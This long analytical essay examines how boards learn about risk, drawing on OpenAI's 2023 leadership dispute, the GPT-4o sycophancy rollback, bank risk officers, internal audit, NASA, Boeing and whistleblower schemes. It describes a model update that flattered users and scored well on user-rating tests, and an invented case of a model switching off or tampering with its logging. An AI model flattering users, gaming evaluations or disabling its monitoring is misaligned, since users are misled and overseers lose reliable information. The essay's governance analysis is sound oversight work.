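Both press reports come from an article by Keach Hagey in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025.

In each of these cases, the directors first heard the truth from a source other than Altman. The list consists of grievances and leaves out whatever he reported promptly, so it isn't a fair sample of what he told them. But it shows how much they depended on luck. If D'Angelo had skipped the dinner, the board might not have learned who owned the fund.

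The evidence that executives did not tell the board is strongest for the launch of ChatGPT. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about hearing nothing beforehand. Zilis has children with Musk, but her account matches Toner's. Altman's best defence is that ChatGPT used a type of model that outside developers already had and OpenAI expected only a modest research preview, so an executive could honestly have thought the launch too minor to mention to the board.

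The test in India also happened. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress who wrote to Altman about it, noted that Microsoft first denied testing GPT-4 there without approval, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the test carried little risk but set a bad precedent, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Directors who hear only about dangerous releases can't tell whether staff are following the review process, and they need to know this before a dangerous model arrives.

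### The screenshots and the memo

Mira Murati testified that when she was chief technology officer, Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who led the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* adds that she called this a "misalignment", which is milder and leaves room for a misunderstanding.

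AI Directory reports that Murati then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. If so, the check worked because she contacted the person Altman had cited. Musk's lawyers argued at trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, a governance expert they paid $1,500 an hour, told jurors that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. He was assuming the lawyers' facts were true, and Murati's reported testimony contradicts one of them, that the model was released without a review. A board would want to know that its chief executive had wrongly described a safety review as unnecessary, even if someone caught the error.

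The directors did learn of it, through Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, recorded in October 2025, he said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Sutskever had no layers of management above him and could speak to any director, but he held back because of who was on the board.

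When several directors left, Sutskever raised his concerns with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and at least one of them asked for supporting screenshots. He compiled a 52-page memo and sent it to those three as a disappearing email. On the first page, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He did not show the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

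The memo had much the same weakness as the board's other information, because it depended heavily on one person. Sutskever recalled that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. In one section he accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion, but he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through review. He had named people the directors might want to question, but did not know whether anyone had contacted them. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

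In March 2024, Isaac (2024) reported that Murati had approached the board with concerns about Altman, but Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever contacted her, and that his and Murati's concerns then materially advanced the board's own. Directors who heard similar complaints from both could easily have thought they had two independent sources when much of the evidence came from one of them. The evidence could still be accurate, and screenshots are harder to dispute than recollections, but calling Kwon would have been a more independent check than talking to Sutskever again.

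Murati testified that her criticisms were "completely management related", according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, and did not describe the dispute as one about safety. Many of these criticisms appear in a document she wrote in September 2022 and apparently shared with Altman. After Altman's dismissal, she was the first to sign the staff letter against the board, and later testified that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process. Sutskever called that process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

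### WilmerHale's conclusion

After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024. The firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. When Toner repeated her accusations two months later, OpenAI cited the safety finding in its reply.

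That finding is compatible with Toner's account. A director could believe that every released model is safe, but stop trusting what she hears about the next one after discovering that she received a false statement about which models had passed review. WilmerHale's phrase "breakdown of trust" could cover this as well as a clash of personalities. The finding does count against the popular theory that the directors had seen a frightening technical advance, a theory Toner also rejected.

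OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't see how WilmerHale dealt with the three matters McCauley confirmed. She also doubted Taylor's impartiality, because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board and the two had known each other for a long time. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. The company's own directors oversaw the inquiry, as at Wells Fargo, but OpenAI made far less of its inquiry public.

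Altman denied under oath that he had misled anyone in the company or fostered a "toxic culture of lying", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I think so", according to The Mendocino Voice. His denials conflict directly with Murati's testimony, but they were general answers about his honesty and can't establish what Kwon had told him about one model.

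### Checking the only source

A board that hears about the company mainly from its chief executive can check what he says more easily than what he leaves out. Toner could check the claim that a safety board had approved three enhancements by asking for the approval records, but she couldn't have asked about the test in India before she knew it existed.

Even occasional checks can catch false statements. Suppose a chief executive makes 30 checkable statements to his board in a year and three are false. If directors choose six at random and ask for the underlying records, they have about an even chance of finding at least one false statement. An executive who expects these checks has good reason to be careful with all 30. The checks would not catch a launch he never mentioned, so directors also need a complete list of launches and reviews to choose from.

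A chief executive may also influence who sits on the board that oversees him. Toner testified that Altman stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board and generally proposed candidates with commercial backgrounds instead. The experts under consideration included Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI. In April 2023, Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board, citing a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company sold access to models from OpenAI and its competitors, so the objection had some substance. Toner thought it was an excuse, because the directors had already agreed that only training competing models would disqualify a director, and because D'Angelo had recently become more active in overseeing the company.

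The testimony establishes that directors did not hear important things from Altman, but not why. For the test in India, the decisive records would be drafts of the next board agenda and messages showing when he learned that approval was missing. If he knew and somebody removed the item from the agenda, that would be withholding. If he learned after the meeting, or no one was responsible for telling the board about such tests, poor process would be the better explanation. For GPT-4 Turbo, investigators would need whatever Kwon wrote to Altman. A clear statement that the model required review would be hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, but a vague reply about legal requirements might be consistent with one.

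The pattern of omissions would also help distinguish disorganisation from concealment. A disorganised executive should forget to report good news about as often as bad, whereas one hiding problems should mostly leave out the embarrassing items. Not telling the board about ChatGPT's launch, which was not bad news, fits disorganisation or indifference to the board. The missing approvals and the ownership of the fund were more awkward to disclose. Five cases that critics selected are too few to settle the matter, but an investigator could compare a full year of board papers with what Altman knew at each meeting.

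### When the testers felt uneasy and the numbers looked good

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, went wrong without any sign of concealment. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

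OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail. Before a launch, staff ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, along with safety tests that could block a release but mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced model designers also talked to the new version in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by users' ratings and patterns of use.

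The automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and they worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it decided to launch the update.

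OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Similar ratings then helped judge the updated model. Since it had been trained partly to win users' approval, it was likely to do well on such a test, so the good score gave staff little new information.

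A hypothetical example shows how informative the testers' unease could have been. Suppose 5% of updates are seriously sycophantic. These pass the A/B test 95% of the time, compared with 90% for sound updates, because users like them slightly more. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 10% of the sound ones. If an update passes, the chance that it is sycophantic is still about 5%. If testers are also uneasy about it, the chance rises to 25%. Someone who counts two favourable results against one vague complaint would launch, even though only the complaint is much help in detecting sycophancy.

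Numbers are also easier to defend in a meeting than impressions. An A/B result comes with a sample and a comparison, while a tester who says that something feels wrong has to explain what, and may not be able to. Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem when they could not quantify their concern about cold O-rings. An executive who overrules a metric has to defend a personal judgement, but one who follows it can point to the data if the launch fails. A summary for the board could have truthfully reported that the update passed its safety checks and that users preferred it, and directors reading it would have had no reason to ask about flattery.

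OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday users' feedback and internal signals had made it clear that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The quick response limited the harm, but it depended on behaviour that ordinary users could see. They would have been much less likely to notice a model that behaved well in conversation but interfered with its logging program.

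OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It said it would add specific tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In the invented example, blocking every update that made testers uneasy would stop three sound updates for each sycophantic one, so a short delay to find out what was bothering the testers would do much less harm than a permanent veto. The testers had noticed something about the tone, and a colleague who knew the sycophancy research might have recognised it within a day.

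The account does not identify who approved the launch or describe how the testers' concern reached that person. If the decision-maker spoke to the testers and preferred the metrics, OpenAI's new rule addresses the failure directly. If a manager had already reduced the testers' comments to a line about style, the rule would help only if the next manager passed on the original words.

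## Do independent reporting lines help?

Directors who depend on the chief executive for information could set up an independent reporting line, which reaches the board without passing through the managers responsible for the work. A company can do this by giving its risk officer access to the board, hiring internal auditors, or having engineers report to a chief engineer instead of a product manager.

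A second reporting route helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose the four-layer chain delivers 41% of warnings, and a second route delivers 50% and fails independently of the chain. Both would fail for about 30% of warnings (0.59 × 0.5), so about 70% would arrive. If the second route failed whenever the chain did, only 41% would arrive.

Two reporting routes often start with the same person. Suppose that 40 of every 100 warnings stop at the evaluator because she doesn't recognise them or doesn't write them down. The chain still delivers 41 and the other route 50, but both draw from the remaining 60. Even if the routes are otherwise independent, only about 57 of the 100 warnings arrive by at least one route. A shared boss has a similar effect. At Wells Fargo, the retail division's risk officer reported to the head of the division she was supposed to check.

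An independent reporting line can also improve the reports managers send up the usual one, because a manager who expects an auditor to check his summary has a reason to make it accurate.

### Risk officers at banks

Much of the evidence comes from banks, because large banks publish details of their risk officers and their losses are easy to measure. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 American bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank on whether it had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They then measured the average fall in each bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in the following year, which was 4.7% across the sample.

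A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 5.4% smaller fall in comparisons between banks, and a 13.2% smaller fall in comparisons of the same bank over time. On a typical bad day, shareholders would therefore have lost about 4.4% or 4.1%, respectively, instead of 4.7%. Banks that scored well before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

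These banks also seemed at first to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the difference largely disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for larger banks holding more of them. That weakens the case, because those securities set off the crisis and a good risk officer should have warned about them. Having a risk officer was not enough, since every bank in the sample had one by 2008.

A bank's caution may also explain both its lower risk and its stronger risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. The banks that did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. Comparing the same bank across years removes the effect of differences between banks that never change, but not the effect of a new chief executive who sells risky assets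 and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result. The score does not record whom the risk officer reported to, so it measures status more than reporting lines.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, recorded who the risk officer reported to at 85 large American banks. The banks' shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned 24 percentage points more than banks with no record of a risk officer reporting to either the board or the chief executive. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive returned 28 points less than that same group.

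Only seven banks had the first arrangement and six the second, so a few unusual banks could have produced the result. The implied gap of 52 points is twice the average loss, which is more than a reporting line could plausibly explain. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that other differences between the banks might be responsible and that they had no valid statistical way to rule this out. They also found that having a risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, and each meeting per year with returns about 5 points higher, so the overall association was positive only for committees that met at least seven times a year. The average committee met about four times.

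All these banks had chosen their own arrangements. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed that choice for the larger ones by requiring a risk committee at banks with more than $10 billion in assets and a chief risk officer at those with more than $50 billion. The rules require the officer to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*.

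*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add these roles with banks that did not. Risk fell after the law passed, but this was a general trend that the new committees and officers did not cause. A before-and-after comparison of the newly compliant banks alone would have made the roles seem effective. The researchers also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold, and again found no effect from risk committees. There were too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to repeat this comparison for risk officers (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2023), so the evidence on officers is weaker.

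Of the three bank studies, this one provides the best evidence about cause and effect, and it found no effect on risk. However, it covers banks near the thresholds, not the largest ones, and it didn't measure what directors knew. The three studies may be consistent if a strong risk officer helps where leaders want to hear from one, while leaders who don't can fill a compulsory post with somebody they will ignore. Drexel LeBow, the business school where one of the researchers works, drew the milder lesson that companies might do better by fitting such roles to their own problems than by having a general law impose them.

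### Auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. Under professional standards, they report to the board, usually through its audit committee, on the assumption that they will speak more freely to directors than to the managers they are checking.

Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested that assumption on 172 experienced internal auditors and found the reverse. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk of fraud to the audit committee than to management, and they rated the risk lower when reporting to the committee. One possible reason is that a manager can quietly fix a problem, whereas a committee may open an inquiry, and the auditor still has to work with the managers afterwards.

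Career prospects seem to matter as well. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) gave 79 internal auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a large investment. Auditors who reported to management shifted their risk ratings towards management's view when audit was a training ground. Otherwise, the reporting line made no significant difference to the ratings. Auditors also recommended the investment more favourably to the committee than to management, which the researchers had not expected.

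Other experiments are less discouraging. Internal auditors were somewhat less likely to call a faulty procedure a serious weakness when management, rather than the audit committee, had the main influence over their work. Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam (2009) found in *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* that a strong relationship with the audit committee did not seem to affect Australian auditors' readiness to report a breakdown in risk procedures. In all of these experiments, auditors responded to invented cases and had no real boss to fear, so the results are better evidence about which pressures auditors feel than about how much real reports change. Together, the experiments suggest that changing whom an auditor reports to may achieve little if the people she audits still control her next job.

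### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, heavily polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

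Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change how auditors were assigned and paid at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

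Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The reform cut false passes by 80%, to around 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants in the reform, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants in the reform responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

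Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with higher pay but no risk of a repeat measurement could still file a false report. If auditors weren't assigned, those known for leniency would still win business, even with repeat measurements. They also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further.

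An AI developer's board could copy most of the package by appointing the auditors, paying them from its own budget and having a separate team rerun a random fifth of the company's safety evaluations. If a team had distorted five of its reports, the reruns would cover at least one of them about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). However, competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model recognised a test, whereas engineers sampling the same chimney should get similar numbers. Repeat checks would therefore work best on verifiable evidence, such as how many times a model tampered with its logs. The factories cleaned up partly because the regulator was willing to punish them, so truthful reports would not make an AI developer safer unless its board acted on them.

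### NASA after Columbia

NASA reorganised after losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The accident board had recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and not responsible for schedules or programme costs. Only this authority could waive technical requirements, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly. The second power addressed a failure common to both shuttle disasters, in which staff who worked for the programmes that needed to fly had classed O-ring erosion and foam loss as minor.

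NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, then reorganised it in 2006 so that much of it ran through the engineering departments of its field centres. Engineers, safety specialists and medical staff now each have a chain of authority separate from the programme managers, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

A review in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's next flight, tested the new arrangement. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching because foam might break off one part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections but decided to launch. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station, so the danger was to the vehicle and the programme,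 not to their lives. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this and did not appeal. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

The reform improved the flow of information. In 1986, the officials who approved Challenger's launch had not heard the engineers' objection, whereas Griffin heard his objectors' reasons in full and answered them. The safe landing doesn't show that he was right, just as the 24 successful flights before Challenger's last hadn't shown that the O-rings were sound. A less senior engineer with the same worry might also have kept quiet.

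The shuttle's safety record after Columbia is weak evidence that NASA's reorganisation helped. NASA flew 22 more missions and lost none, but the shuttle had suffered two disasters in its first 113 flights, and at that rate there was still about a 68% chance of 22 safe flights in a row. NASA had also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, which might explain any improvement.

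### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers had reported mainly to the business leaders whose schedules they could delay. In September 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, the company announced that engineers would instead report to its chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive. The board created a permanent committee on aerospace safety, and Boeing set up a new safety organisation. Boeing later restructured the unit whose employees grant approvals on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration.

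In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair, but nobody had made the required record, so no inspector knew to check that it had been closed properly. In 2025 the board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Engineers could not have used a new reporting line to warn about work that nobody had recorded.

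An expert panel convened by the FAA at Congress's direction published its findings on Boeing in February 2024. The experts had begun work before the door panel blew out, and had read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed over 250 people. They found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. They also found that the restructuring of the approvals unit had left managers fewer opportunities to interfere with its members or retaliate against them, but that some remained, particularly over salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

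Events at the factory support that concern. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed one of its members to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The alleged pressure came four years after Boeing had moved its engineers. A single allegation can't show whether such pressure had become rarer since 2016, when 39% of respondents to an internal survey reported undue pressure. If true, though, it shows that formally independent employees can still be pressed by colleagues outside their unit.

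NASA had separated its technical authority from responsibility for schedules, whereas Boeing's approvals staff still depended on the company for their pay and jobs. But the comparison is uneven, because NASA's arrangement was tested at one senior meeting under intense public attention, and Boeing's in thousands of routine production-line decisions.

### An audit team inside an AI developer

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) proposes that AI companies adopt the three lines model, which is standard in other industries. The teams that build and sell the product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as safety, security and compliance form the second line, which advises and challenges those teams. Internal audit, the third line, takes no part in the work and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their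 jobs.

A chief risk officer would tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that estimate. In the invented case, the research manager reported the logging problem as mitigated after fifty clean runs. An auditor would ask whether fifty runs were enough to call the problem mitigated, who had accepted them as evidence, and whether the company had a rule about it. She would not have to decide whether the model was safe.

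Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of test results, examine how staff choose which tests to run, and check that the company follows its own safety framework. They could also try to predict later results from early ones, which would show how far a test generalises beyond laboratory conditions. He writes that it is difficult to tell whether an audit team would have changed the best-known case, the 2023 dispute between Sam Altman and OpenAI's directors.

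*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the choices involved. The most important is what to audit, for which the paper distinguishes three levels.

| What the auditors examine | A question they might ask in the invented case | Cost and disruption | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Does the interference return on longer tasks? | High | Quickly |
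| The systems around it | Would anyone notice if a model switched off its logging? | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | How did six attempts become one line, and who could have reopened the matter? | Low | Slowest |

Governance audits are the cheapest and the most relevant to upward reporting, but an auditor who never looks at a model can't tell whether an accurate-sounding summary is accurate. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining the levels, even though this costs more in total. They favour a mixed team, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists. Insiders can handle the most sensitive material, while outsiders add expertise and some distance from management.

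Audits are harder to time at an AI company than at a bank. Major models appear about every 110 days, so three releases would pass between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules, with frequent or continuous checks where things change quickly. They also suggest limiting how much secret material each auditor sees, for example through tiers of access or a secure room.

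### What developers have adopted

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires each company to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company is handling the most serious risks adequately. Each company decides who that person is and how they work, so signing the code doesn't prove that a company has an audit team. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole. Existing checks mostly covered particular models or computer security.

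By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not publicly described a team of internal auditors who examine safety decisions and report to the board, though each had parts of one. OpenAI's board has a safety committee, but the committee has no publicly known audit staff. At Anthropic, the two stress-testing employees who reviewed the 2025 pilot risk report were closer to the second line than the third, because nothing public indicates that they answer to directors. METR's reviewers are outsiders whose access depends on Anthropic's permission. Google's parent, Alphabet, has internal auditors overseen by a board committee, but their existence does not show that they examine Google DeepMind's model evaluations.

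Some of the gaps Schuett described have therefore narrowed. He wrote that developers did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function. OpenAI now has something like a board risk committee, and Anthropic has something like a chief risk officer, although that officer also helps make the decisions.

### Objections and replies

Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and most of them could do safety research instead. Schuett accepts that an audit team's value depends on whether its members can spot a bad practice. Developers can ease the shortage by hiring outside specialists for particular audits, or by starting with governance, where experienced auditors from banks or airlines could do much of the work. An auditor does not need to understand reinforcement learning to notice that two of the six logging incidents succeeded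 and that the chief executive's summary left them out.

Audits can also delay a release if they involve testing the model again. Reviewing how staff reported last quarter's findings need not delay anything, but the auditors may then discover a distorted report only after the company has released the model. A board has a stronger reason to wait for the audit before a decision the company can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

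Managers object that a direct line to the board cuts them out, and the economic case for a strict chain of command gives them some support. An auditor may misunderstand an odd result that the team could have explained quickly. A company can address this by showing managers each finding before it goes to the board and giving them a few days to reply in writing. The directors should receive both the auditor's original words and the manager's reply, because otherwise managers could use their right to comment to edit the finding. Directors also have limited time, and Schuett notes that several uncoordinated sources of assurance can fatigue a board. A new audit team that only adds another long report could therefore make important warnings harder to find.

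The most serious objection is that management may capture the auditors. In a survey reported by Bank Director's *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer*, 81% of banks said that their risk officer reported directly to the chief executive. At an AI developer, auditors' shares create a further problem. If an auditor owns $2 million of her employer's stock and expects a delayed launch to cut the share price by 3%, she can expect to lose $60,000 if her honest report delays the launch, even if nobody threatens her.

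The Gujarat experiment suggests how to resist capture. Directors would choose the head of audit, set her salary, paid in cash, and decide whether to dismiss her, and someone else would repeat a random sample of her team's work. The experiment by Hoos and colleagues also gives a reason not to promote auditors into the teams they have been checking. Anthropic could also send the audit reports to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members would lose nothing from a delayed launch. None of these safeguards would help if the directors preferred not to know, since they would choose the auditor.

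## Do confidential channels and protection from retaliation help?

Auditors who report to the board still depend on what employees write down and are willing to tell them. Suppose the evaluator in the invented case sees her manager reduce the logging problem to one line. She can keep quiet, report the problem through another channel inside the company, tell an outsider such as a regulator or a journalist, or resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman warned that the people who care most about a decline in quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

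An employee deciding whether to report a safety problem weighs whether the report would change anything against what she might lose. Suppose she would give up $40,000 to see the problem fixed and thinks an internal report has a 30% chance of getting it fixed. She also sees a 5% chance of losing her job over the report, which would cost her $500,000. The report's expected benefit to her is $12,000 (0.3 × 40,000) and its expected cost is $25,000 (0.05 × 500,000), so she keeps quiet even though she thinks retaliation is unlikely.

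Anonymity makes retaliation less likely. If it cuts the chance to 2%, the expected cost falls to $10,000 and she reports. But investigators can't easily question someone they can't identify. If that lowers the chance of a fix to 20%, the report is worth only $8,000 to her, so she keeps quiet again. A channel that lets investigators exchange messages with her without learning her name avoids much of this drop in the chance of a fix.

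A law that let her recover 80% of her losses would reduce the expected cost to $5,000, even if her name were known. A $50,000 reward for a successful report would raise the value of reporting to $27,000, just enough to persuade her without any protection. Immunity matters most to people reporting their own mistakes, such as an engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet.

Anonymity offers little protection when few people know the facts. If only the evaluator and her team lead saw the two successful attempts, any report that mentions them points to her. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, 2019) showed that investigators can protect informants by sometimes investigating when nobody has complained. Suppose ten teams in a hundred send a report, and the company reviews all ten plus 30% of the others. Only ten of the 37 reviews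 follow a report, so a manager under review can't be confident that somebody on his team complained.

### Hotlines and what a rise in reports means

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports from employees of over 900 listed American companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, a firm that runs hotlines for other companies. Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher tended to have about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and to pay about 20% less in settlements. They also tended to pay less in government fines.

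The hotline may not fully explain the result. A company whose managers listen is likely to receive more reports, and also to face fewer lawsuits for reasons unrelated to the hotline. All the companies had also chosen to buy a hotline service. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that a company with many complaints must be in trouble.

The number of reports depends on how many problems exist and what share of them staff report. If a company has 100 problems and staff report 20% of them, it receives 20 reports. If the problems fall to 80 and staff report half, it receives 40. An executive who saw only the totals might think the number of problems had doubled. To estimate the share reported, the company could take incidents it discovered in other ways, such as through monitoring software, and check how many an employee had already reported.

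More reports also mean more false and trivial ones. In NAVEX's figures for 2023, the median was about 1.6 reports per 100 employees, and companies substantiated a little under half of those they investigated. At the median rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would receive about 80 reports a year, many of them about personnel disputes. Spending two hours on each would take one person four working weeks, which is little time if even one report concerned a dangerous model. A channel open to the public can still receive too many reports to handle. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

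A false accusation harms a colleague, which is worse than wasting time, so investigators should check logs before they draw conclusions about anyone. They also need to avoid dismissing accurate reports. Human reviewers at Anthropic mistook accurate automated flags for false alarms, and an employee's report would be just as easy to dismiss.

### Rewards and retaliation

In the fraud cases that Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined, 82% of the named employees alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. That figure probably overstates the risk of making an ordinary internal report, because the cases don't include problems that managers quietly fixed.

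In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found better evidence that fear of losing a job suppresses reports. When states raised unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly to a worker, employees made more complaints about workplace safety to the federal regulator.

The US also pays some informants. The SEC awards between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and the False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of what it recovers. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Aiyesha Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared parts of the country where court rulings had changed how much informants could expect to receive under that act. Larger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them, which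 suggests that the money did not mainly attract baseless claims.

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 22 insiders who had brought whistleblower lawsuits against drug companies, and 18 of them had first tried to fix the problem internally. Companies worry that rewards for whistleblowing tempt staff to skip internal channels and go straight to the authorities. The study suggests that many people turn to outsiders only after managers have had a chance to act, though its sample is small and it relies on the insiders' own accounts.

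### Limited immunity in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, then realised that pilots would hesitate to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA began receiving the reports instead, under what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot sends NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. Analysts can call her with questions, then return the strip as proof that she reported and remove identifying details from the record. They send warnings about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them.

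In exchange, the FAA waives any fine or licence suspension if the pilot broke a rule inadvertently, reported within ten days and has no recent violations. It can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate rule-breaking.

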